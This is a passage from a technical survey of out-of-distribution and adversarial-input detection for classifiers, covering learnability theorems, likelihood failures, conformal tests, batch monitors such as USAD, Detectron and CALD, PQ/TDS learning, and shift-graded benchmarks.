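| N(2,1) | 0.68 | 0.32 | 64% | 0.92 |
| N(4,1) | 0.95 | 0.05 | 99% | 0.998 |

This gives the "degree" to which a source is OOD an exact meaning for a known pair of distributions. Against N(1,1), the best possible detection rate at 5% false alarms is 26%, which would look like a failure on a benchmark. Nobody knows the two densities for real photographs, so researchers can't calculate the TV distance, but a good detector gives a lower bound on it. If a detector's true rates are 5% false alarms and 10% misses, the distance must be at least 0.85. A bad result is only weak evidence that the distributions are close, because the detector may have ignored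 the difference between them.

A network's features can lose information that distinguishes two sources of inputs. Applying any function to the inputs can preserve or shrink the TV distance between the sources, but can't increase it. Li and colleagues trained a network on images of airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on images of dogs. People can tell dogs from all three, but the distance-based detector had an AUROC of only 0.537 because training hadn't required the network to learn what separates cats from dogs.

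### Learning from training examples alone

A real learner doesn't know P either. It has a finite set of training examples from P and none from Q. In ordinary classification, if the family of possible classifiers is not too rich, a learner with enough labelled examples is guaranteed to come close to the best classifier in the family, whatever distribution the examples come from. Fang, Li and colleagues asked whether OOD detection has a similar guarantee in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024).

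In this setting, test inputs are a mixture, with an unknown share α coming from an OOD source. The learner picks a rule from a fixed family, and the rule's risk is its average error on that mixture. OOD detection is learnable if, as the number of training examples grows, the learner's risk approaches the lowest that any rule in the family could achieve. The same rate of improvement must hold for every pair of training and OOD sources under consideration.

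Fang and colleagues first proved that this is impossible if every pair of sources is allowed, unless all the rules in the family flag the same inputs. The obstacle is overlap, the inputs that both sources can produce. The handwritten ring is one such input, since it makes up one in ten digits and one in 26 letters. To make the fewest errors, a detector should accept rings if letters make up less than about 72% of all scans, and flag them if letters make up more. A learner that has seen only digits has the same data in both cases, so it can't choose the right rule for both.

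Removing the overlap is not enough. Even if the two sources never produce the same input, OOD detection is not learnable when three conditions hold:

- For every input, at least one rule in the family flags it.
- There is no limit on how many different inputs a rule may accept.
- The family has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that its rules can divide into accepted and flagged in every possible way.

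A finite VC dimension normally makes ordinary classification learnable, and neural networks of a fixed size generally have one. In OOD detection it is part of the problem, because a family of classifiers with finite VC dimension can't draw a boundary around every shape the training data might take, and OOD data may fall in any gap it leaves. Fang and colleagues proved similar theorems for AUROC.

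They also found that OOD detection is learnable under some conditions, such as when there are finitely many possible inputs, the network is large enough, and there is again no overlap. Digital images technically meet the first requirement, since a 28-by-28 scan with 256 shades of grey has 256⁷⁸⁴ possible versions. But that number has 1,889 digits, and the theorem applies as the training set grows without limit, so it gives no useful guarantee for a training set of 60,000.

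In a second positive case, there are only finitely many training distributions. Detection is then learnable exactly when, for each distribution, a single rule can be nearly the best both at accepting its inputs and at flagging every OOD source that might accompany it. In a third case, the inputs lie in a bounded space, and the OOD inputs are at least a minimum distance from the training inputs. Fang and colleagues did not settle when detection is feasible for OOD inputs that closely resemble the training data, and they concluded that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

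Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, replied that part of this pessimism comes from the definition of learnability. Uniform learnability requires a number of training examples, fixed in advance, that is enough for every allowed pair of sources. Non-uniform learnability still requires the learner to reach the desired accuracy eventually, but the number of examples it needs may depend on the source and have no upper limit.

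Suppose every OOD input lies further than a known distance τ from every input the training source can produce. A learner can then accept any input within τ of a training example and flag the rest, without ever accepting an OOD input. False alarms become rarer as the training examples cover more of the distribution. The learner can measure the false alarm rate on new examples from the training source and stop collecting data once the rate is low enough.

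In one dimension with τ = 0.1, each ball covers an interval of length 0.2. Covering training data spread over an interval of length 1 takes at least 5 balls, and a length of 1,000 takes at least 5,000. With no limit on the spread, no number of examples is enough for every source, so detection is learnable only in the non-uniform sense. If the training data must fit within a region of known size, detection becomes uniformly learnable.

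| Assumption (the two sources never overlap) | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | no | no |
| A gap of known size between them | yes | if the training inputs lie in a region of known size |
| One of the two densities cannot change abruptly | yes | if the training inputs lie in a region of known size |
| Training inputs fill a region with no dents or holes, and have a density | yes | no, in two or more dimensions |

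The third row partly answers the question Fang and colleagues left open, because it allows OOD inputs right next to training inputs. If the OOD density is zero wherever training inputs occur and can't rise steeply, only a few OOD inputs can lie very close to a training example. A detector that accepts only inputs within small enough balls around the training examples will therefore accept few OOD inputs.

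The first row gives a stronger negative result than the earlier theorem, because it holds for any family of rules and also for non-uniform learning. Suppose training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the OOD source always produces one particular number in that range. The training examples almost certainly won't include that number, but they will also miss nearly every other number in the range. The learner can either flag everything it hasn't seen, including almost all future in-distribution inputs, or accept the one number it was supposed to catch. Rules of the form "accept everything except one point" have a VC dimension of only 1, and Garov and Chaudhuri used them to disprove a conjecture of Fang and colleagues about when detection is learnable. They also showed that no learner can guarantee an expected error below α(1 − α) for every non-overlapping pair. If half the inputs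 are OOD, that bound is 25%.

### Why low density is not a definition

One way to avoid naming an alternative is to call an input OOD if its density under the training distribution is low. Generative models, which learn to produce new images like those in their training set, can often estimate this density, also called the likelihood. A detector would flag images to which the model assigns a low likelihood.

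*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) showed that using likelihood to detect out-of-distribution inputs can fail completely. For a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, new CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and photographs of house numbers averaged 2.389, where a lower figure means a more likely image. The model was not trained on house numbers. Each image has 3,072 dimensions (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), so the average gap is about 3,300 bits per image, which corresponds to a density ratio of 2³³⁰⁰ in favour of the house numbers. A model trained on pictures of clothing likewise assigned higher likelihood to handwritten digits than to clothing, and two other kinds of generative model behaved in the same way. However, a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 images.

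Nalisnick and colleagues traced the effect partly to the spread of the data, and the narrow bell curve from earlier helps show how. If each of 3,072 dimensions is drawn independently from the training distribution, N(0,1), the density is highest at the centre, but nearly all draws lie about √3,072, or 55, from it because there is much more volume further out. Draws from the narrower N(0, 0.5²) lie about 28 from the centre. They all have a higher density under the training distribution than its own draws do, so a detector that flags low densities will miss them. But the TV distance between the two distributions is almost 1, and a detector that measured distance from the centre would make practically no mistakes.

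Some researchers therefore proposed flagging inputs whose density is unusually high or low compared with the training data. Zhang and colleagues doubted that the reasoning behind this proposal explains the results on photographs. They argued that a house number would never appear among CIFAR-10 images, even in an unlimited sample, so its true density there should be zero and the model must have estimated it wrongly. They also showed that when the training and OOD distributions overlap, a wrong model of the training data can detect OOD inputs better than a perfect one, because its errors may happen to bring its scores closer to the likelihood ratio.

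Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argued that estimation error was not the only problem. Adding even the slightest Gaussian noise to either set of photographs gives every possible image a density above zero. More importantly, they showed that even the true density depends on how the input is represented.

Which of two inputs has the lower density can depend on how the inputs are described. Suppose a workshop cuts square tiles, and the density of side lengths is 0.2 per centimetre at 1 cm and 0.4 per centimetre at 3 cm. By side length, the smaller tile is more unusual. To describe the same tiles by area, we divide each density by 2s, the rate at which the area s² changes with the side s. The densities become 0.2/2 = 0.1 per square centimetre for the small tile and 0.4/6 ≈ 0.07 for the large one, so the large tile is now more unusual, although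 the tiles and their frequencies are the same. Le Lan and Dinh proved that a suitable reversible change of description can give inputs almost any ranking by density. For images, the definition of density gives no reason to prefer pixel values to, say, their logarithms.

The likelihood ratio and the TV distance don't have this problem, because a change of description multiplies both densities by the same factor. Zhang and Wischik argue in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* that the ratio is the principled method, although researchers often present it as a repair for density scores. But computing the ratio requires specifying a second distribution, which the low-density rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

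### Detecting attacks and withstanding them

If the threat model allows it, an attacker chooses the alternative after seeing the detector. A detector only has to flag an altered image, not classify it correctly, but Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that this advantage is at most a factor of two in the size of the attack, if computing time is unlimited.

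A classifier is robust at distance ε on an image x with correct label y if it labels x and every image within ε of x as y. A classifier with a detector need only label x as y and, for every other image within ε, either answer y or flag the image. Flagging the unaltered x counts as an error, because otherwise a detector that flagged everything would be perfectly robust. Both definitions assume that changes of up to ε don't alter the correct label.

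Tramèr showed how to turn any detector that is robust at ε into a classifier that is robust at ε/2 and never refuses to answer. Given a possibly altered image x′:

1. Run the detector. If it accepts x′, return the label it gives.
2. If it flags x′, search all images within ε/2 of x′ for one that it accepts, and return that image's label.
3. If there is none, guess.

Suppose an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to reach x′. The search in step 2 will always find an image, because x itself lies within ε/2 of x′ and the detector accepts it. The search may find a different accepted image first, but that image is also within ε/2 of x′, so it is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x. The detector is robust at that distance, so it labels the image y.

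Error-correcting codes work on the same principle. If a sender transmits each bit three times, a receiver who gets 001 knows that at least one bit was flipped. The receiver can detect up to two flipped bits but can correct only one, by choosing the nearer of 000 and 111.

Step 2 is far too slow for real images, so the construction is impractical, but it needs no training data beyond what the detector used. Tramèr argued that a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does, so a detector that implies a much more robust classifier should arouse suspicion. He checked 14 published detectors, and for 12 of them the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than the best then known. One CIFAR-10 detector reported 75% robust accuracy against changes of up to 2.9 in L2 distance. That implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy against changes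 half that size (1.45), where the best then known reached 30%. Most of the detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks that weren't designed to evade them, and later attacks broke many of them.

The reduction also works in the other direction. A classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust at ε by flagging any image that has a differently labelled neighbour within ε/2. Tramèr found that published results for defences with mathematically proven robustness closely fit this factor of two. On CIFAR-10, the best classifier had a proven robust accuracy of 39% against changes of up to 4/255 per pixel, and a detector had 37% at 8/255.

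### Problems with a known or limited alternative

The impossibility theorems concern detectors that must work for every source in a very large class. They don't show that a particular detector will fail on a particular source. If a hospital wants to catch knee X-rays sent to a chest classifier by mistake, it can collect several hundred of them and train a second classifier to distinguish them from chest X-rays. It then has examples from both P and Q, so the ordinary guarantees for classification apply.

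The limits also depend on the detector judging one input at a time and always giving a verdict. A single draw from N(1,1) is hard to tell from a draw from N(0,1), but the average of 100 draws almost always reveals which distribution they came from. Tests can therefore do better on batches, and detectors that are allowed to abstain can also have guarantees.

Tramèr's result links robust detection to robust classification without proving either impossible, and human vision suggests that robust classification of photographs is possible. The result covers the worst change within a given distance, so it does not rule out a detector that reliably catches one known attack. The proof also requires a distance measure under which two steps of ε/2 never add up to more than ε. The usual measure for adversarial patches, which are printed stickers that an attacker places in a scene, lacks this property,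 so the theorem does not apply to them.

The positive theorems are just as hard to apply to a particular case. Drawing balls around training examples requires a value for the gap τ, and a hospital can't work one out from its own chest X-rays because the gap depends on images it has not yet received. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors do better in practice than the theory predicts because real data and the usual benchmarks happen to have convenient properties, such as a wide gap between the training and OOD images.

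## Statistical tests with guaranteed error rates

A hospital can set its detector's false-alarm rate in advance using only the detector's scores on ordinary chest X-rays, without specifying an alternative distribution. To limit the number of wrong answers the detector fails to flag, the hospital also needs a batch of the new inputs and some assumptions about their labels.

### Conformal p-values

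Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, studied a way to convert any detector's score into a p-value, which is small when the score would be unusual for an in-distribution input. The designer sets aside n in-distribution inputs that played no part in building the detector, called the calibration set, and scores them. For a new input,

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as extreme) / (n + 1).

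Suppose the hospital has 999 calibration X-rays, and 9 of them have more extreme scores than a new image. The new image's p-value is then (1 + 9)/1,000 = 0.01. If the hospital flags every image with a p-value of 0.01 or less, its false-alarm rate is 1%. This is because the score of a new image from the same source as the calibration images is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks, and 10 of those ranks lead to a flag. The result holds for any score and any training distribution.

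The argument doesn't guarantee a minimum detection rate. A detector that scored images at random would also have valid p-values, but it would flag 1% of knee images, the same rate as for chest images.

The 1% is also an average over all the calibration sets the hospital might have collected, but the hospital has only one. If that set contains few unusual X-rays, the hospital will flag too many ordinary images for as long as it uses the set. With 999 calibration images and a threshold of 0.01, the hospital's actual false-alarm rate will be between about 0.5% and 1.7% for 95% of possible calibration sets. Bates and colleagues showed how to raise the p-values so that they are valid for, say, at least 90% of calibration sets. With 1,000 calibration inputs, this adjustment raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038. The detector then flags fewer inputs, which also lowers its detection rate.

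The 1% limit applies only to images from the same source as the calibration set, so a hospital that wants answers on images from a new scanner has to include some of them in the set.

### When bad inputs are rare

Suppose 100 of 100,000 inputs are bad, and a detector has a 95% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate. It flags 95 bad inputs and 4,995 good ones, so only 95 of its 5,090 flags, or 1.9%, are correct. The table shows what happens at lower false-alarm rates if the detector still catches 95 bad inputs. This assumption is generous, because a stricter threshold usually lowers the detection rate too.

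| False-alarm rate | Good inputs flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,995 | 1.9% |
| 1% | 999 | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | about 100 | 49% |
| 0.01% | about 10 | 90% |

Low thresholds also require large calibration sets. The smallest possible conformal p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a threshold of 0.01% needs at least 9,999 calibration inputs.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure lets a user limit the average share of flags that are false. To keep it below 10%, the user sorts the p-values of all m test inputs from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.1 × k/m, and flags the first k inputs. Bates and colleagues proved that this works for conformal p-values, even though these p-values all depend on the same calibration set.

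The procedure can meet this guarantee by flagging nothing. With 999 calibration inputs, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001. When testing 100,000 inputs, the procedure can flag those with a p-value of 0.001 only if there are at least 1,000 of them. Only about 100 good inputs will have that p-value, and there are only 100 bad inputs in total, so the procedure will almost always flag nothing. With about 10,500 calibration inputs, it could flag 95 bad inputs if they all had more extreme scores than every calibration input.

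### Testing a batch

Statisticians usually combine weak evidence from many inputs using Fisher's method, which sums −2 ln p over the batch and raises an alarm if the total is too large. It assumes the p-values are independent, but conformal p-values aren't. If the calibration set has too few extreme scores, every p-value in the batch tends to be too small. Bates and colleagues showed that when a large batch is three times the size of the calibration set, a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% becomes 20.5%. For the unluckiest tenth of calibration sets, the rate is above 70%. They also derived a correction that restores the 5% rate.

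Batch tests also miss some out-of-distribution inputs, so Bergamin, Mattei and colleagues (2022), in *Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests*, proposed using a typicality test and a score test together. For example, if the training distribution is a standard bell curve in each of D dimensions, the typicality test checks whether the inputs' average squared distance from the centre is close to D, its expected value. The score test checks whether the squared length of the inputs' vector sum is too large.

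- If the inputs all lie close to the centre, their average squared distance is too small, so the typicality test detects them. Their sum is short, so the score test does not.
- If the batch is one ordinary input repeated ten times, the average squared distance is normal and the typicality test misses it. But the squared length of the sum is 100 × D, when ten independent inputs would give about 10 × D, so the score test detects it.

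Bergamin and colleagues combined the two results with Fisher's method and found that the combination was more accurate overall. They did not claim it would detect every alternative, and it would still miss a shift that changes neither quantity.

Batch tests can also detect attacks. In *USAD* (2026), Zhou, Tian and colleagues compared a batch of incoming images with a reference set of clean ones, using features from the network's last layer before the logits. They measured how spread out the features were across the batch and how much each image's features changed when they added small random noise to its pixels. They included the second measure because adversarial images often lie close to a boundary between classes. To set the threshold, they pooled the clean and incoming images, divided them at random many times and recomputed the combined measure each time. The test raises an alarm only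 if the observed difference is larger than 95% of those from the random divisions, which limits false alarms to 5%.

The main experiments used CIFAR-10 and the projected gradient descent attack. This attack repeats the small gradient-based steps of Goodfellow and colleagues while staying within a budget of 4/255 per pixel. In a second version, the attacker knew the test and also tried to make the test's measure small. The table gives the share of fully adversarial batches that the tests detected. SAMMD, an earlier test, mainly compares average features.

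| Batch size | SAMMD, ordinary attack | USAD, ordinary attack | USAD, attacker knows the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29% | 100% | 82% |
| 20 | 49% | 100% | 99.8% |
| 50 | 83% | 100% | 100% |

Using two measures made the test much harder to evade. When Zhou and colleagues used only the spread of the features, an attacker who knew which measure they used reduced the detection rate for batches of ten from 100% to 19%. These figures come from one kind of detector-aware attack, so a better one might reduce detection further.

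USAD detects attacks much less often when clean images are mixed in. For batches of 50, detection fell to 90% when 40% of the images were adversarial and to 35% when 20% were. If 100 adversarial images are scattered at random among 100,000, about 95% of batches of 50 will contain none, and most of the others will contain only one. The test is therefore better suited to concentrated attacks than to those that send one image a day. An alarm also doesn't identify the adversarial images in a batch or prove that there are any, since Zhou and colleagues point out that a harmless shift can trigger the test if it changes the same features.

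In some applications, inputs arrive continuously and there is no natural batch. Guo and Su (2026), in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, monitored software that predicts where nearby vehicles will go. Their method divides the stream of prediction errors into blocks and measures how far each block, D, differs from normal driving. It keeps a running total W, which changes after each block to

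W = max(0, previous W + D − ζ),

where ζ is an allowance for ordinary variation. Suppose ζ = 0.2, D is usually 0.1 and the alarm sounds when W exceeds 1. In normal driving, W stays at zero. If snow raises D to 0.5, W grows by 0.3 per block and sets off the alarm at the fourth.

The guarantees cover the average time between false alarms and the worst-case average delay in detecting a change. Raising the alarm threshold makes false alarms rarer but detection slower. The method requires observing the errors, but not knowing in advance what they will look like after the change. A car's sensors can show where another vehicle went a few seconds later, whereas a hospital may wait months to learn whether a diagnosis was right.

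### Has the classifier become less accurate?

Most shifts matter to users only if they make the classifier less accurate, but users cannot measure accuracy directly without labels. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022) introduced an indirect test called Detectron in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*. It trains new classifiers to agree with the deployed one on the training data but disagree with it on an unlabelled batch. This is difficult if the batch resembles the training data, because what a classifier learned from the training data also determines its answers on the batch. If the new classifiers can easily disagree, the training data did not determine the answers, and there is less reason to trust the deployed classifier.

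Detectron works as follows:

1. Train a classifier to match the training labels and to contradict the deployed classifier on the batch. Disagreeing on the entire batch earns less reward than getting one more training example right, so agreement comes first.
2. Remove the inputs on which the two classifiers disagree, and train another classifier on the rest. Repeat up to five times.
3. Record the share of the batch on which any of the new classifiers disagreed.
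4. Do the same 100 times with fresh in-distribution inputs, and raise an alarm if the batch's share is higher than 95% of these results.

A variant replaces the share in step 3 with a measure of how uncertain the classifiers' combined predictions are. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, this variant had the following detection rates:

| Shift | 10 inputs | 20 inputs | 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection of similar photographs | 35% | 56% | 92% |
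| Tissue slides from a different hospital | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Heart-disease records from a different hospital | 45% | 88% | 100% |

The best earlier method in each case detected 33%, 42% and 15% of batches of ten. But all three shifts lower accuracy, so the results don't show whether Detectron also flags harmless shifts. Its theorem proves only that enough extra disagreement implies some shift in the inputs. Ginsberg and colleagues also found that if the new classifiers train for too long, they learn to disagree on almost everything, and disagreement no longer indicates a shift.

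*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that does not require retraining. It draws many random versions of the network's last layer, compares each version's answers on a batch of inputs with the network's usual answers, and records the highest rate of disagreement. A hospital using the monitor does not have to keep the training data, which privacy rules may forbid. Nguyen and colleagues proved that the monitor resists false alarms under harmless shifts and detects harmful shifts with enough inputs, but both proofs require assumptions about the shift and the true labels.

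*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) presents CALD, a more direct test of harmless shifts. It is designed for networks that classify rows of a table after reading a set of labelled examples, with no further training. CALD briefly trains the last part of such a network to classify some labelled in-distribution rows correctly while changing its answers on a batch of 128 new rows. These two goals conflict on ordinary batches, so the error on the labelled rows stays high. The error falls on a shifted batch because the goals conflict less, and this triggers the alarm.

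Nguyen and colleagues tried CALD on 14 datasets and counted a shift as harmful if it lowered accuracy by more than 4.8 percentage points. With a network called TabICL, CALD detected at least 99% of shifted batches on six of the seven harmful shifts and 71% on the other, in heart-disease records. On the seven harmless shifts, it raised false alarms on at most 13% of batches for three, on 24% and 58% for two others, and on every batch for the last two, hospital readmissions of diabetes patients and bank marketing. They also tested 15 other methods, and most of those that detected the harmful shifts well also raised alarms on most of the harmless ones.

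Such errors are hard to avoid. Suppose a classifier is always right about patients under 70 and wrong about a fifth of older ones. If a hospital begins to see more 20-year-olds and fewer 50-year-olds, the inputs change but accuracy doesn't. If the share of older patients rises from 10% to 40%, the error rate rises from 2% to 8%. Accuracy depends only on the share of inputs that fall where the classifier makes mistakes, while CALD's signal depends on all the inputs. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that no monitor based only on the inputs' features can perfectly distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones.

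With 50 calibration rounds, CALD's false-alarm rate is guaranteed to be at most 5% + 1/51, or about 7%. This guarantee applies only when there is no shift at all and the designer fixes the training settings in advance. The detection rates above come from settings chosen using known shifted data, so the guarantee doesn't cover those results, although fixed settings performed about as well on average. Nguyen and colleagues exclude adversarial inputs from the method's scope.

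### Bounding errors whatever their cause

Two theoretical frameworks limit how many test inputs the classifier answers wrongly, without trying to label each input as in-distribution, OOD or adversarial. The same guarantee can cover natural shifts and attacks because it doesn't depend on the cause of an error.

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, introduced the first, called PQ learning after the training distribution P and the test distribution Q. The learner receives labelled examples from P and unlabelled inputs from Q, which can be any distribution. It produces a classifier and a rule for rejecting single inputs. Their algorithm, Rejectron, inspired Detectron and works in a similar way:

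1. Train a classifier h that makes no mistakes on the training examples.
2. Search the same family of classifiers for one that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the accepted test inputs, measured against the whole test set.
3. Reject all inputs on which the two disagree, and repeat until there is no such classifier.

Suppose the correct label is "yes" for numbers inside a single interval and "no" for all others. The training examples between 3 and 6 are labelled yes, and those below 1 or above 9 are labelled no, so the interval could end anywhere between 6 and 9. If many test inputs are near 7.5, Rejectron rejects them because one rule that fits the training data labels them yes and another labels them no.

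When Rejectron stops, at most a share ε of the test inputs are both accepted and misclassified. The true rule agrees with h on all the training examples, so if there were more of these errors, step 2 could have found the true rule and the algorithm would not have stopped. Rejectron also never rejects a training example, so it seldom rejects new inputs from P.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, Rejectron rejects at most a share ε* of future inputs from P, and that at most 2ε* of future inputs from Q are both accepted and mislabelled, where

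ε* = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n.

Here n is both the number of training examples and the number of test inputs, and d is the VC dimension of the family. If d = 10, n = 1,000,000 and δ = 5%, then ε* is about 3.4%. The learner rejects at most 3.4% of ordinary inputs, and it accepts and misclassifies at most 6.8% of the test inputs.

That 6.8% is a share of all test inputs, including rejected ones. If the learner accepts only a tenth of them, up to 68% of the accepted answers could be wrong without violating the guarantee. The share of inputs from Q that the learner may reject is at most ε* plus the total variation distance between P and Q, so if the two don't overlap, it may reject everything from Q.

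A second version of the theorem covers attackers. An attacker who knows the training data, the true rule, the classifier h and the algorithm may replace any number of test inputs with anything. The theorem sets no limit ε on the size of a change, so it covers the cropped and masked images that real attackers use as well as invisible alterations. The learner then receives the whole unlabelled test set before deciding what to reject. It needs the whole set because an attacker who finds one mistake can submit it thousands of times, and the copies look suspicious only as a cluster. In a small experiment with handwritten letters, a variant of Rejectron rejected mostly the repeated mistakes in one set-up and mostly the capital letters that were missing from training in another.

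The impossibility theorems for OOD detection don't apply here, because the learner sees test inputs and may accept a foreign input if it labels it correctly. But the guarantee has demanding assumptions of its own:

- A single true rule must give every input the same label in training and in testing. The handwritten ring, which could be a zero or a letter O, breaks this assumption.
- The true rule must belong to the chosen family. If the best rule in the family has an error rate of η, no learner can guarantee combined errors and rejections below the order of √η, and the square root of 1% is 10%.
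- The VC dimension must be small compared with n. For d = n = 1,000,000, the formula gives an ε* of more than 10, which is no limit at all. Large neural networks can easily have a VC dimension this high.
- Someone must be able to find the best-fitting classifier in the family for any set of labels. This is computationally intractable in general, even for some very simple families.

Dziedzic, Rabanser and colleagues (2022) tried to bring the idea closer to practice with *p-DkNN*, which adds an abstention rule to an ordinary trained network. The rule compares an input with its nearest validation examples in every layer, and the network answers only if statistical tests show that one class is significantly closer. The researchers showed that the method fits the PQ framework and tested it on inputs from other datasets and against attackers who knew how it worked. To get past it more often, attackers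 had to change what the image showed. Under the error-region definition, some of those images may not count as successful attacks.

*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) proposed a second framework, TDS learning, to avoid the intractable search. The learner receives the same data but accepts or rejects the test set as a whole. If it accepts, its classifier must have a low error rate on the test distribution. The learner must accept with high probability if the training and test distributions are identical.

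For example, suppose a straight line through the origin separates two classes of points in a plane, and the training data determine its angle to within one degree either way. Only points in two thin wedges have uncertain labels. The learner counts the test points in the wedges and accepts the test set if there are few enough. Its labels for points outside the wedges will be right however else the test set has shifted. If the training points follow a round bell curve centered on the origin, only about 1.1% of them fall in the wedges, so an unshifted test set passes.

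Another of their tests compares averages, variances and higher-order statistics of the features in the two sets. If enough of these match, a polynomial that fits the training data must also fit the test data, because its squared error is also a polynomial and so depends only on these statistics.

| | PQ learning | TDS learning |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Labelled training examples, unlabelled test inputs | The same |
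| What the learner may reject | Single inputs | The whole test set |
| If there is no shift | It rejects few inputs | It very probably accepts |
| If there is a shift or an attack | Few test inputs are both accepted and mislabelled | If it accepts, few test inputs are mislabelled |
| Main assumptions | One true rule, from a family with a limited VC dimension | One rule that fits both sets well; for the fast algorithms, training inputs that follow a simple known distribution |
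| Computing cost | A search that is intractable in general | Fast for some simple families, exponential for others |

The training distribution must be simple, such as a bell curve, which excludes raw photographs and X-rays. Even when it is simple, certifying the test set can take much longer than ordinary learning. For rules in which adding a feature can never turn a yes into a no, known methods learn from d features in time that grows roughly as 2 to the power √d, but Klivans and colleagues proved that any TDS learner for such rules needs time exponential in d.

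*Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proves that rejecting a whole test set and picking out the bad inputs are equivalent tasks when the training distribution can be anything, although the first looks easier. The proof converts any efficient TDS learner into an efficient PQ learner. If the TDS learner accepts the test set, the PQ learner accepts every input. If it rejects, it has distinguished m test inputs from m training inputs. When the training inputs are replaced with test inputs one at a time, the verdict changes somewhere along the way, so each replacement contributes on average about 1/m of the difference. This yields a weak detector for single inputs.

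The conversion then applies such weak detectors repeatedly to divide the input space into regions. It rejects regions where nearly all the inputs come from the test set. In regions where the TDS learner accepts, it uses that learner's classifier. Regions with almost no test inputs can receive any label, since errors there barely affect the test error.

The equivalence also means that known obstacles to PQ learning apply to TDS learning. Without assumptions about the training distribution, even learning to separate two classes with a flat boundary is at least as hard as a long-standing open problem in learning theory. Klivans and colleagues avoid this difficulty for flat boundaries by letting the learner request the correct labels of inputs it chooses before it sees the test set. With these labels, an efficient algorithm achieves the PQ guarantee for any training and test distributions. To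 use this method, a hospital would need experts to label whichever images the algorithm chose, including artificial ones.

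## Benchmarks that grade or recheck how far inputs have shifted

Few real classifiers meet the assumptions behind these guarantees, so engineers mostly judge OOD detectors on benchmarks. Most benchmarks label each image as either in-distribution or OOD, which puts a dog breed missing from the training data in the same category as a page of random dots. Some researchers have replaced the yes-or-no label with a scale, and others have checked the labels by hand.

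### Near and far

The simplest scale has two grades, near and far. Valdenegro-Toro describes near-OOD inputs as close to the training data in a network's feature space and hard to detect, and far-OOD inputs as distant and easy to detect. *COOkeD* (2025) instead calls an input near if only its class is new, and far if its appearance has changed too. For a classifier of cat and dog photographs, that rule makes an ordinary photograph of a wrench near and a pencil sketch of a fox far. Measuring distance in feature space could easily reverse those labels.

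Other papers use more grades than near and far. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) adds "adjacent" OOD, where new inputs share almost everything with the training data, such as the same face with a different expression. It warns that good results on near and far tests give no assurance about such cases. For text, *OpenAutoNLU* (2026) uses four grades: new classes from a familiar topic, new classes from other topics, texts from another dataset, and gibberish.

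In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) graded OOD collections by measurement rather than judgment. They used CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, to calculate four distances between each collection and the training set, then used a clustering algorithm to sort the collections into near, mid and far. Photographs of house numbers were graded mid for networks trained on CIFAR images but far for those trained on TinyImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet. With ImageNet itself as the training set, the same procedure produced only two groups.

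The best detector depended on how far the inputs had shifted. For convolutional networks, a common design for images, scores based on the margin between classes did best on near OOD inputs. Scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive as the shift increased.

### The Incremental Shift benchmark

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) grades individual images by how far they have shifted instead of sorting them into OOD and not OOD, because there is no exact degree of difference at which an image becomes OOD. The paper compares the label to the sorites paradox: removing one grain never seems to stop a heap of sand being a heap, yet removing enough grains eventually does. A benchmark that goes by labels would also treat "African bush elephant" as a new class for a network that had learned "African elephant", even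 though bush elephants are African elephants.

Their in-distribution set is ImageNet-1K, the standard version of ImageNet with 1,000 classes. The images to be graded come from ImageNet-21K, the much larger collection that contains it. Each image receives one distance for semantic shift and one for covariate shift, calculated as follows:

1. Write short texts that each combine a class with a style, such as "a photo of a fox". For each text, write a second that changes only the class and a third that changes only the style.
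2. Use CLIP to turn every text into a list of numbers, its features. Learn a rotation of these lists that makes the first half respond to the class but not the style, and the second half to the style but not the class.
3. Apply the same rotation to CLIP's features for images. CLIP gives an image and its caption similar features, so a rotation learned from text should also work on images.
4. Compare each half with the same half for every ImageNet-1K image, and record the distance to the closest.

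In symbols, the semantic shift of an image x is

D_sem(x) = min over in-distribution images z of dist(x_sem, z_sem),

where x_sem is the first half of the rotated features and dist depends on the angle between two lists. The covariate shift uses the second half. In practice, Long and colleagues took the tenth-closest image, because a single closest match can be a fluke.

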